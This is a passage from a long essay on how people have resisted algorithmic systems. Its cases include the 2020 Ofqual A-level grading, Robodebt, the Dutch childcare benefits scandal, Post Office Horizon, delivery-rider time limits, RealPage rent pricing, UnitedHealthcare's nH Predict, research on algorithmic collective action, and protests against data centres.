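In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past students got an A*. With q at 6.5 per cent, p at 5.2 per cent and r at 0.89, the prediction for 2020 is 7.9 per cent. In a class of 35, that gives A*s to the three students their teachers ranked highest. The same calculation leaves about 3 per cent of the class without a pass, so the student ranked 35th provisionally fails. The model didn't use the teacher's predicted grade for that student, which might have been a C. A final step moved the grade boundaries nationally, which could raise or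 lower the grades of students close to a boundary.

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students that year and the total over the earlier years, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual ignored them, and in between it combined them with the grades predicted from past results. A school with 8 students that year and 24 over the previous three has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got 30 per cent of the weight.

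This was statistically reasonable, but it helped students in small classes, because they kept their teachers' generous grades. Private schools had more of these classes. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8 per cent of private schools' entries came from classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and state-funded. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, but people could easily understand the gap between those two increases, and it was hard to defend.

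### Four days in August

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the grades that teachers had submitted and raised 2.2 per cent. Most students took several subjects, so the totals in Ofqual's tables imply that about two thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Most reductions were by a single grade, but that could be enough for a student to lose a university place. National results were slightly better than in 2019, but this didn't comfort students who were angry about their own lower grades.

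The students all got their results on Thursday 13 August. The algorithm had lowered so many grades that any student affected almost certainly knew another. Each also knew that the others were opening their results that morning, so the grievance became common knowledge almost at once.

Many students had expected unfairness. *The impact of COVID-19 on A Level exams in England* (Bhopal and Myers, 2022) draws on interviews with 53 students after the exams were cancelled. Students from every background identified inequalities in the new system. Some distrusted their teachers' judgement and would rather have sat the exams, but by August the remedy was to use teachers' grades. Three days before the results, Cuthbert (2020) warned in *A-Levels 2020* that many families still wrongly believed most grades would come from teachers.

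The Scottish government had already backed down over a similar model. Students received their results on 4 August, and within about a week the education secretary restored the grades that the model had lowered.

On 14 August students marched to Downing Street. One placard in Tes, a magazine for teachers, graded the education secretary, Gavin Williamson: "G Williamson: Predicted C, Awarded U", where U is a fail. The same day Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a London comprehensive, began a legal challenge with his solicitors and the campaign group Foxglove, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). Two days later hundreds of students gathered outside the Department for Education, Associated Press (2020) reported. They chanted "Fuck the algorithm" and, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Hundreds of A-level students protest over results downgrades*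 (2020), wanted Williamson to resign and universities to honour their offers.

On Monday 17 August Williamson gave in and let students have the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The government could do this quickly because it already had a teacher's grade for every student. It also had to hurry because GCSE results for younger students were due that Thursday. The Conversation's *Gavin Williamson, Ofqual and the great A-level blame game* describes how the reversal left popular universities short of places and less selective ones short of students, and made competition tougher for the next year's applicants.

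A few hundred protesters would not normally change a national policy in a weekend, but parents, teachers, lawyers and members of the governing party were complaining too. Nobody can say how much the chant contributed to the change.

### Who the tweets blamed

Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023), in *The algorithm will screw you*, studied 18,239 British tweets posted between 12 August and 3 September. They first looked for words that were much more common in the tweets than in ordinary web text, and found four possible culprits: the algorithm, Ofqual, the government and the students. They then looked at how the tweets' grammar assigned responsibility. Writing that the algorithm "caused today's chaos" presents the algorithm as the actor, while "the algorithm used by Ofqual" presents it as a tool that Ofqual chose to use.

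Tweets usually described the algorithm as the one acting, especially early on. Towards the end, they more often gave that role to Ofqual, the government, and individuals such as Williamson and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor. They mostly described students as acted upon. Many tweets referred to "the government's algorithm" or "Ofqual's algorithm", which Heaton and colleagues think blurred who was to blame.

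The early focus on the algorithm partly reflects how the researchers collected the tweets. Every search term included the word "algorithm", so a tweet that called for Williamson's resignation without using that word would have been left out. The grammar of a tweet is also a rough guide to blame, since people say that a car hit a child and still blame the driver. The researchers described the shift towards ministers from their reading of prominent tweets and did not count how many blamed whom.

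The shift is believable, though, because the protests changed in the same way. Five days after the government gave in, students were back in Westminster chanting "Get Gav Gone" (Duncan, 2020, *Gavin Williamson*).

Some commentators, including social scientists, thought the students had picked the wrong target by chanting against an algorithm. Benjamin (2022), in *#FuckTheAlgorithm*, replies that these critics took one chant in isolation. Placards also attacked Williamson, the prime minister and the Conservative Party, and some, such as "people not postcodes", objected to judging students by where they lived. In Benjamin's view, other people's decisions reached the students through the algorithm, so anger at the algorithm could also reach those people.

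The slogan also had the advantage of being familiar. Benjamin traces the hashtag back to at least 2011. Artists used it to complain that Instagram was hiding their work, and someone was selling it on badges two years before the protests. In December 2020, medical staff at Stanford chanted it after an algorithm put senior doctors ahead of them for COVID-19 vaccines. Benjamin's examples show the phrase spreading between disputes, but a selection of tweets isn't enough to establish whether it led anyone to protest who otherwise wouldn't have.

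In the terms used for older protests, the algorithm was a substitute target, but a limited one, because the students still needed Williamson to change the grades, whereas a miller facing a crowd could lower his price himself. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm*, hopes that a "critical audience" like these students can do more to correct algorithms than technical explanations do. The audience must know that the algorithm has judged them, though, and in the slower cases many people didn't know or thought the mistake was their own.

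### A debt made from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for welfare payments that the government said they shouldn't have received. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other six, truthfully reporting that she was earning nothing. The software would calculate her income as A$500 every fortnight, including when she was out of work. If she couldn't find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government could claim she owed it money.

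The government began sending letters on a large scale in the second half of 2016, at up to 20,000 a week, and recipients quickly found one another. By January 2017 volunteers were collecting their stories on a website called #NotMyDebt and journalists were reporting them. The scheme still lasted almost three more years.

Australians could win their own welfare debt cases without helping anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish rulings of this kind. An appeal might have produced a public judgment, but the government didn't appeal and kept using averaging. In November 2019 lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid got the government to concede in the Federal Court that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid. A judge later found that the government had claimed unlawful debts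 from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Mark Withnell had misled another department while officials were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Wilson's deception may have isolated victims further, because the Ombudsman was among the few people outside the government who could examine thousands of complaints together.

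The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It referred nobody for prosecution. The title of Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) quotes the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by the welfare agency without warning. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had escaped.

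Victims have had more success in getting compensation. The government refunded what it had collected and added A$112 million in a 2020 settlement. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### A childminding agency in Eindhoven

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had defrauded or misused the childcare benefit system. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality to assess risk.

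The model only chose people for checking, and a rule that officials applied afterwards caused the financial ruin. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid the last few hundred euros, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

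In 2014 the authority stopped paying about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Fraud investigators had selected the agency, so the risk model did not cause these families' troubles. Unlike most victims, many of them had the same lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who saw the same unexplained decisions in file after file. Parents elsewhere could spend years believing they had made a mistake with their paperwork, until the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws connected their cases and two persistent members of parliament demanded documents.

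In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found fault with ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet took political responsibility by resigning the next month. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office, and prosecutors declined to bring a case against the tax authority. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, but many were still waiting for the government to assess the rest of their losses.

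### "You're the only one"

British post offices are often small shops run by self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Software errors could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls under their contracts, so they had to pay the money or risk losing the business. It also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

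When Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a £2,000 shortfall and followed its instructions, the shortfall doubled. Helpline staff told her that nobody else was having this problem, though they were telling subpostmasters all over the country the same thing. People in her village, who could vouch for her honesty, helped her repay the money and went to court to support her, but they didn't know about the other cases.

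For many victims this isolation lasted most of a decade. In 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, one of the seven, organised a meeting in a village hall. He and 554 others later sued. In December 2019 a judge ruled that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls, and the Post Office settled for £57.75 million. Most of that went to legal costs and the investors who funded the case.

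The scandal had therefore been public knowledge for years when ITV broadcast a drama about it, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, in January 2024. A careful newspaper reader could already have known most of what it showed, but millions of people watched it in the same week and talked about it. More than a million people signed a petition asking for the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, to lose an honour, and she gave it up. Within days the government promised a law to clear the convicted subpostmasters, and parliament passed it in May.

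*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd) puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Many more lost money without going to court. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of the claims it had received (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*). But *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the process has been slow and adversarial. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report described the effect on victims as "disastrous" (summarised in Post Office Horizon Inquiry, 2025). Publication of the rest was delayed again in 2026. Police were waiting for it before recommending any charges (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*), so legal responsibility remained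 unsettled more than 25 years after the first losses.

The publicity also helped users of an earlier program, Capture, which some branches used between 1992 and 2000. Several of them came forward after the drama, and consultants concluded in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too. A compensation scheme for its users opened in October 2025.

### Why the students won so quickly

| | A-level grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
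|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared date | Yes, 13 August 2020 | No, letters arrived over several years | Only for some groups | No |
| Visible peers | Classmates | Yes, online within months | Few, outside the Eindhoven group | Very few until 2009 |
| Simple remedy | Yes, the teachers' grades were ready | Easy to stop, expensive to repay | No, each family's history had to be reviewed | No, courts had to reopen convictions |
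| Named minister | Gavin Williamson | Several in turn | Several in turn, then the whole cabinet | Rarely, as the Post Office ran itself day to day |
| Victims' standing | Students of every class, backed by parents and teachers | People who had claimed benefits | Often poorer families with immigrant backgrounds | Respected locally until accused |
| Time until the government gave way | 4 days | About 3 years | About 6 years from the Eindhoven case | About 20 years to the court's ruling |

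The A-level students had every advantage in the table, so we can't tell from their case which ones mattered. The slower cases help a little. Subpostmasters were trusted with their villages' pensions but waited longest, so good standing wasn't enough to bring a quick remedy. Robodebt's victims found one another early and could name a minister, but they still had to wait for a court case, perhaps because backing down meant repaying hundreds of millions of dollars, which Williamson's A-level reversal did not.

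The cases also differ in whether people were accused of wrongdoing. This difference is not in the table, but it may matter as much as those that are. In the three slow cases, the government or the Post Office accused people of owing money or stealing it. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an Australian member of parliament, describes pensioners, students and jobseekers trying to prove their innocence under a system that treated them as guilty. People accused of fraud have good reason to keep it private. Nobody suspected the students whose grades were lowered of cheating, so they could complain openly.

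The shared results day probably helped most by making the protests grow faster. Students who would join only after many others had could see people protesting while they were still angry themselves. The television drama later gave Horizon's victims a similar shared date, though it came more than twenty years after the software was introduced.

### Scores that few people protested against

These four cases are famous because people eventually resisted. Other governments have scored people on benefits for years with far less trouble.

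From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients might be breaking the rules. The model used more than 300 facts about each person, including age, sex and command of Dutch, and the city could call in people with high scores for an investigation. The city's auditors warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results, and the city stopped using it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained the model, and their 2023 investigation, *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, found that being a woman or a parent, or speaking poor Dutch, could raise a person's score. Hardly anyone had marched against the model, and the letters calling people in for an investigation didn't tell them their scores. A mother who received one couldn't know that having children had counted against her.

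France's family benefits agency has scored households since about 2010, using a system that covers nearly half of the population. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for older versions and published it in 2023. People with low incomes and some disabled people who worked had higher scores. In 2024 fifteen organisations challenged the system in France's highest administrative court. This resistance came from organisations with lawyers and programmers, after more than a decade in which few of the people being scored had objected publicly.

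Both systems fit the worry about diffuse control better than the A-level case does. Their effects were spread over many years, and people got a visit from an inspector rather than a score they could see. Still, a system can change without much protest. Rotterdam's auditors ended a doubtful system before most of the people affected knew it existed. Some recipients may also have approved of fraud checks, or felt unharmed by a check that found nothing.

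Rotterdam also took part in SyRI, a national system that combined government data to look for fraud in particular neighbourhoods, including two in the south of the city. Residents there worked with a trade union to oppose it, and the mayor ended the city's project in 2019. A court struck down the law behind SyRI the following year. The residents didn't know their individual scores either, but they knew which neighbourhoods officials had chosen and could talk to their neighbours.

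A British case from 2025 ended almost as quickly as the A-level one. The tax authority used travel records to identify families who seemed to have left the country, and suspended child benefit for about 23,500 of them. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, so the British records didn't show them coming home. Reporters at *The Detail*, a Belfast news site, and the *Guardian* spotted the pattern that autumn. Within weeks the authority apologised and promised to review the suspensions. There was no large protest or famous slogan, but the mistake was easy to explain, many of the families could prove they had never moved, and officials could restart payments without changing the law.

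### Whether blaming the algorithm let people off

On 26 August 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Two weeks earlier he had called the results "robust", as Nerlich (2020) notes. The word "mutant" suggested that the algorithm had gone wrong by itself, but Ofqual's model had kept grades close to those of earlier years, as ministers had asked in March. The students Johnson was addressing had spent those two weeks blaming his education secretary.

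The excuse doesn't seem to have convinced many people. In the most popular tweet that day in Heaton and colleagues' collection, a user asked who had set the algorithm's parameters and answered "ministers!". The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* also said that humans were to blame. The Conversation's article argues that Williamson had tried to blame Ofqual too, counting on the public to know little about the regulator, and that this also failed. This fits the experiments in which people were less outraged by a program's decision than by a person's but held the organisation about as responsible in both cases.

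Naming the software had different effects in the other cases. The subpostmasters had to name Horizon, because if it was reliable, they were thieves. They had to establish that the computer was wrong before anyone would ask who had known about it. The name "Robodebt" drew attention to automation, which was part of what was wrong, since no clerk could have sent 20,000 letters a week. But averaging incomes would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Dutch parents brought down a government while most of the public had barely heard of the risk model, because they could blame the tax authority.

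Blaming an algorithm therefore seems to protect the people in charge only if the public doesn't also blame them, and in these cases it mostly did. Yet a minister the public blames can still keep his job. Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's top civil servant both lost their jobs within two weeks of results day, while Williamson kept his for another year and received a knighthood in 2022.

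## Resistance to algorithms used by companies

People who dislike a company's algorithm can often leave, unlike Australians who received a Robodebt bill from their government. A driver can switch to another app, and a tenant can move when the lease ends. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and warned that exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways served their customers badly, those who cared most about good service moved their goods to lorries. These customers would also have complained the loudest, and losing their business hardly affected the railways, which could count on public money.

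Grievances can also stay hidden when workers quit. A platform that replaces half its drivers every year doesn't have to find out why they left, and the drivers who leave rarely meet their replacements.

### How riders' speed shortened their deadlines

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of food delivery. The original post on the social network Weibo drew 3.16 million views, according to Chuang (2020), which translated the report. *Renwu* found that Meituan, one of the two largest platforms, had cut its time limit for a three-kilometre delivery from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

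Riders unintentionally helped shorten the delivery time limits. Late deliveries cost them money, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic. The software then used their faster times to set tighter limits, which Caixin Global (2020) called a vicious cycle. A rider who slowed down alone would only lose pay. If all the riders in a district had slowed down for a month, the same software might have given them more time, but thousands of competitors would have had to agree to do it. Many riders take orders on several platforms at once, according to Global Times' *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers*, but leaving one platform for another didn't help much because the main platforms put riders under similar pressure.

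Some riders had already gone on strike. The Nation's *China’s Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* described their boss as "faceless" and their pay formula as secret, and noted that censors quickly suppress news of labour unrest. Accident figures were also public. Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* reported that accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324 in Shanghai in the first half of 2019. These figures showed that the work was dangerous, but a reader could still blame reckless riders. *Renwu* connected the accidents to the time limits, which no rider could have done from his own orders alone.

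Sixth Tone reported that both platforms responded within about a day. Ele.me promised not to punish couriers with good records for lateness, and Meituan added an eight-minute buffer. Ele.me also gave customers a button to allow the rider a few extra minutes. Critics saw the button as making customers responsible for a time limit the company had set.

Binding rules took much longer. In 2021 Chinese regulators told delivery platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". The same year police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who ran online groups where thousands of riders shared advice and complaints. In April 2026 a national policy required platforms to file their algorithms with regulators and to consider the views of unions and workers' representatives before changing pay or delivery times, according to People's Daily Online's *New policy to strengthen rights for new occupations*.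 A courier interviewed for Infobae's *China entrega nuevas normas a repartidores y reordena el trabajo en plataformas* (2026) expected things to go back to how they were once daily routine took over. Under draft rules from October 2026, a person would normally have to decide whether to ban a worker's account, and companies would have to answer objections within 48 hours. City News Service's *China Drafts Rules to Rein in Algorithms That Manage Gig Workers* adds that workers could download their own work records, which would make the records easier to compare.

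By late November 2026, Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping, Ele.me's new name, had stopped fining riders for late orders. But City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders* reports that late riders now lose points, and that a low score can lead to worse orders or a suspension. Losing points is probably better than losing money on every late order, but it may be harder to protest against. Riders can compare fines, but a rider who gets a long trip across town can't be sure whether the software is punishing him.

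*Renwu* deserves much of the credit for the promises of 2020. The later rules had other causes too, including the government's campaign against price wars between platforms.

### Forty-five drivers and 76,000 trips

American ride-hailing drivers know what they earn from a trip but often not what the passenger paid, so they often cannot tell what share the platform kept. That share may be 40 per cent of one fare and 20 per cent of the next. *FairFare* (Calacci, Dalal and Di, 2025) describes a tool, developed with a drivers' union in Colorado, that pools drivers' trip data to find the pattern. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips.

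The union's organisers said the tool influenced the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to disclose more about how they operate. This is their own judgement, and 45 volunteers may not be typical of the state's drivers. But the fact that drivers had to build software to find out how platforms divided their fares was enough reason for a legislator to support disclosure, even without an exact average.

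Pooling pay data matters most when a change helps some workers and hurts others. In 2020, the American delivery service Shipt introduced a new pay formula. A worker who asked one friend about it might have heard that pay had gone up. Workers then sent screenshots of their pay to a program that Calacci helped build, which showed that about 40 per cent of them had taken a cut.

### Rents and prices that customers couldn't compare

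RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It became a public issue in October 2022, when ProPublica reported that the software drew on private data from competing landlords. Renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters alleged that the landlords had used the software to push rents above competitive levels.

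The settlement papers estimate overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. If a rent of $1,800 includes a 5 per cent overcharge, the tenant loses about $86 a month, and she can't tell this from an ordinary increase. She could move, but the next landlord may use the same software.

These tenants didn't have to find one another, because an American class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position, including people who don't know they have lost money. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. About $222 million will remain after legal fees and expenses, before the cost of administering the settlements, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* The minimum first payment is $10. Claims continue against RealPage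 and the landlords that haven't settled.

A separate case changed the software. In May 2026, a judge approved the Justice Department's agreement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The agreement puts the company under a monitor. It also bars RealPage from selling algorithms that use competitively sensitive data that is less than a year old or comes from active leases (Mondaq, *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*). RealPage admitted no liability. California, New York and Connecticut have passed their own laws on pricing algorithms. Landlords can still let software recommend a rent, so someone applying for a flat may notice no difference.

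Shops can also charge customers different prices for the same thing. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an American campaign group, published a test in which several hundred volunteers added the same groceries to their Instacart baskets at the same time. For some items, the highest price was 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said it varied prices at random and didn't use personal data, but it ended its price tests within two weeks. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't show what anyone else paid, so a shopper still can't tell whether to go elsewhere.

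### Predicting how long a patient needs care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. According to their lawsuit, the insurer relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient needs by comparing the patient with some six million others. The company says the program only guides its staff and doesn't decide coverage.

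The health news site STAT made the program a public issue in 2023, and the family sued that November. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff, who had to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days or risk discipline. If the account is accurate, staff had little more freedom to disagree with the prediction than Louis's management company claimed to have with her tenant score.

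The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time comes from the lawsuit's allegation that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. But so few appeals would mean that refusals were rarely tested, and the insurer could save money on every wrong one that went unchallenged.

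These patients, such as someone recovering from a fracture, can't easily change insurers in the middle of a stay, and Humana, a large competitor, used the same program. In February 2025 a judge let the family's claims for breach of contract go ahead. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the program and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. As of October 2026, the court had not decided whether the family could sue on behalf of other patients or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In a similar case against the insurer Cigna, patients asked that month to represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

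On 4 December 2024, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, in Manhattan. Officials and Thompson's family condemned the killing, while many people frustrated with American health care expressed sympathy for Mangione online (Turan, 2026, *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges in UnitedHealthcare CEO killing*). Mangione pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison. His sentencing is scheduled for 18 December (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*). He also faces a murder charge in New York State, and his lawyers will argue on 10 December that the guilty plea rules out a second prosecution.

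The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, directed anger at an impersonal system against one person, as Arendt feared might happen. Unlike the crowds who told a miller to lower his price, the killer gave Thompson no demand that he could have met. The lawsuit over the insurer's use of the nH Predict algorithm was already a year old when Thompson was killed, and the rulings since then have concerned the insurer's contracts and documents.

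### Resistance without a common target

Some resistance doesn't require people to agree on whom to oppose. The political scientist James Scott lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were taking work from the poor. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) he describes how poor villagers worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice, pretended not to understand and gossiped about mean employers. Scott called this everyday resistance, which needs little planning and avoids open confrontation. A labourer can work slowly for any employer without knowing who is responsible for his poverty.

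People resist companies' algorithms by changing the information the software receives. Job applicants paste keywords into their CVs in white text, which the screening software reads but a recruiter doesn't notice. Some social media users share a screenshot of a harmful post so that the ranking software won't count their reaction as interest in the original.

Secrecy protects people who work around an algorithm, but it also keeps others from learning that they share a grievance. If a trick spreads, the company may notice and change the software. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) describes this as a loop in which users adapt to a rule and the platform then revises it. Adapting can even make a rule harsher, as when Chinese delivery riders sped to meet their deadlines and the deadlines got shorter.

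In 2019, drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash tried a more organised campaign called #DeclineNow, agreeing to refuse orders below a minimum payment so that the software would have to offer more. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found in a mathematical model that this works less well when there are too many drivers. Past a certain surplus, each additional driver hurts those who refuse low-paying orders more than those who accept them. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer compete at the same time.

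### How many people it takes to change a model

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how many people must act together to influence a model that learns from their data. For example, freelancers who want a platform's software to tag them as web developers could agree to put an unusual symbol throughout their CVs and list web development as a skill. If the software learns to associate the symbol with that skill, it will apply the tag to any CV that contains the symbol.

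Let a be the share of people who take part and u the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the symbol. Let d, from 0 to 1, measure how strongly those ordinary CVs point to some other tag. If the company's software learns as well as possible from the data, the trick works on at least this share of CVs:

1 − u × d × (1 − a)/a.

When d is 0.5, a group of 1 per cent succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time if one ordinary CV in a thousand contains the symbol. If one in a hundred does, the guaranteed success rate falls to about 50 per cent. A small group can therefore succeed by choosing a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

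Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real CVs. Fewer than 125 altered CVs were enough when participants could change both the text and the skill tags that the model learned from. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the CVs with the chosen tag. Even then, the model included the tag among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

People may still prefer to let others do the work. In the paper's simple model, joining has a cost c, and someone who stays out still gets a share g of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds c/(1 − g). If full success is worth 1, the cost of joining is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody gains by joining until the group is 60 per cent successful. To get it there, some people have to join while they would still be better off staying out, much like the first rioters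 in Granovetter's square.

Later work shows how much organisation matters. In experiments reported in *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), success could fall from 100 per cent to just under 60 when some members used the wrong symbol or put it in the wrong place. A group in which 10 per cent of members made mistakes did better than one twice its size in which 40 per cent did. But *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that simpler, less coordinated tactics could work on software that recommends content.

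Several groups can also act on the same model. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) calculate how each group's chance of success depends on its size and on how well its goals fit with the others'. A group can estimate this chance even if it knows little about the other groups. People who blame different targets might therefore still help one another if they want compatible changes.

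Companies can also resist users' efforts to influence their algorithms, sometimes for good reasons. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studied differential privacy, a way of training models that limits how much they can learn from any one person's data. This method protects users but also reduces a group's influence over the model.

### Changing the rule or living with it

In Hardt's experiments, success meant getting the model to assign a tag to CVs marked with a symbol. The tag could bring a freelancer work, but the company still decides what the tags are for, and an engineer who notices the symbol can delete it before training. Freelancers have an advantage over most job applicants because the platform learns from their data. When software learns from a firm's existing employees, as pymetrics' software did, rejected applicants have no training data to alter.

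Leaving a platform can be more effective when people do it together. FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026) lists many academics' move from Twitter to Bluesky as one way users resist. A social network becomes less useful to those who stay when their contacts leave. Delivery work is different because a rider who quits may create an opening for another.

Scott thought small acts could add up, and pointed to the many soldiers whose desertion weakened the Confederacy in the American Civil War. An institution may change a rule if evasion becomes expensive enough for it. But the clearest changes in rider pay, rent software and fare disclosure came after somebody compared many people's experiences and a regulator, court or legislature became involved. Private tricks mostly help people while they wait for such changes, which can take years.

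The woman with the gap in her work history could list her three years of caring under the job title "household manager". If the software accepts this, she may get an interview, but the software will still mark down the next carer who leaves the gap in.

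## Data centres and AI companies as targets of public anger

A rejected job applicant has nowhere to picket hiring software, but people can protest at the data centres that run modern AI. Some of these buildings need more electricity than the nearest town. In 2025 and 2026 people in many countries organised against them, sometimes successfully.

Early in 2026 Gallup asked Americans whether they would support an AI data centre in their area. Seventy-one per cent opposed it, many of them strongly, while 53 per cent opposed living near a nuclear power plant. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed local data centres. People mostly gave environmental reasons, such as water use and noise, and many objected that nobody had asked the community.

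Humans First, a right-wing non-profit, organised a national day of protest against data centres on 18 July 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, had predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. One count gives 142 events in 42 states, while The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* gives 120 construction projects in 37 states. Some crowds were small. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, a few dozen people stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke and shouted "We want water, not AI!" A *New York Post* writer at the protest thought they looked mostly left-wing, although the organisers were on the right.

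About 2,000 people marched in Dublin on 7 November and about 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, as Bloomberg reported in *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Others protested at a Microsoft site in Denmark. The coalition Stop Dirty Data Centres said it wanted to halt unchecked construction and keep big technology companies from taking democracy hostage.

### A site, a permit and a vote

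A small town is likely to have only one proposed data centre, which makes it an obvious place for opponents to gather, as the only crossroads on the map was for Schelling's map-readers. The developer needs a zoning decision and perhaps a water permit, and elected officials vote on these at a meeting with a published date. Residents therefore know where to go and when, and they can see how many others have come. They don't have to agree about AI. One may be worried about her well and another about the noise, but both want the same councillor to vote no. Like the guardians of Huddersfield, that councillor can refuse and has to live among the neighbours.

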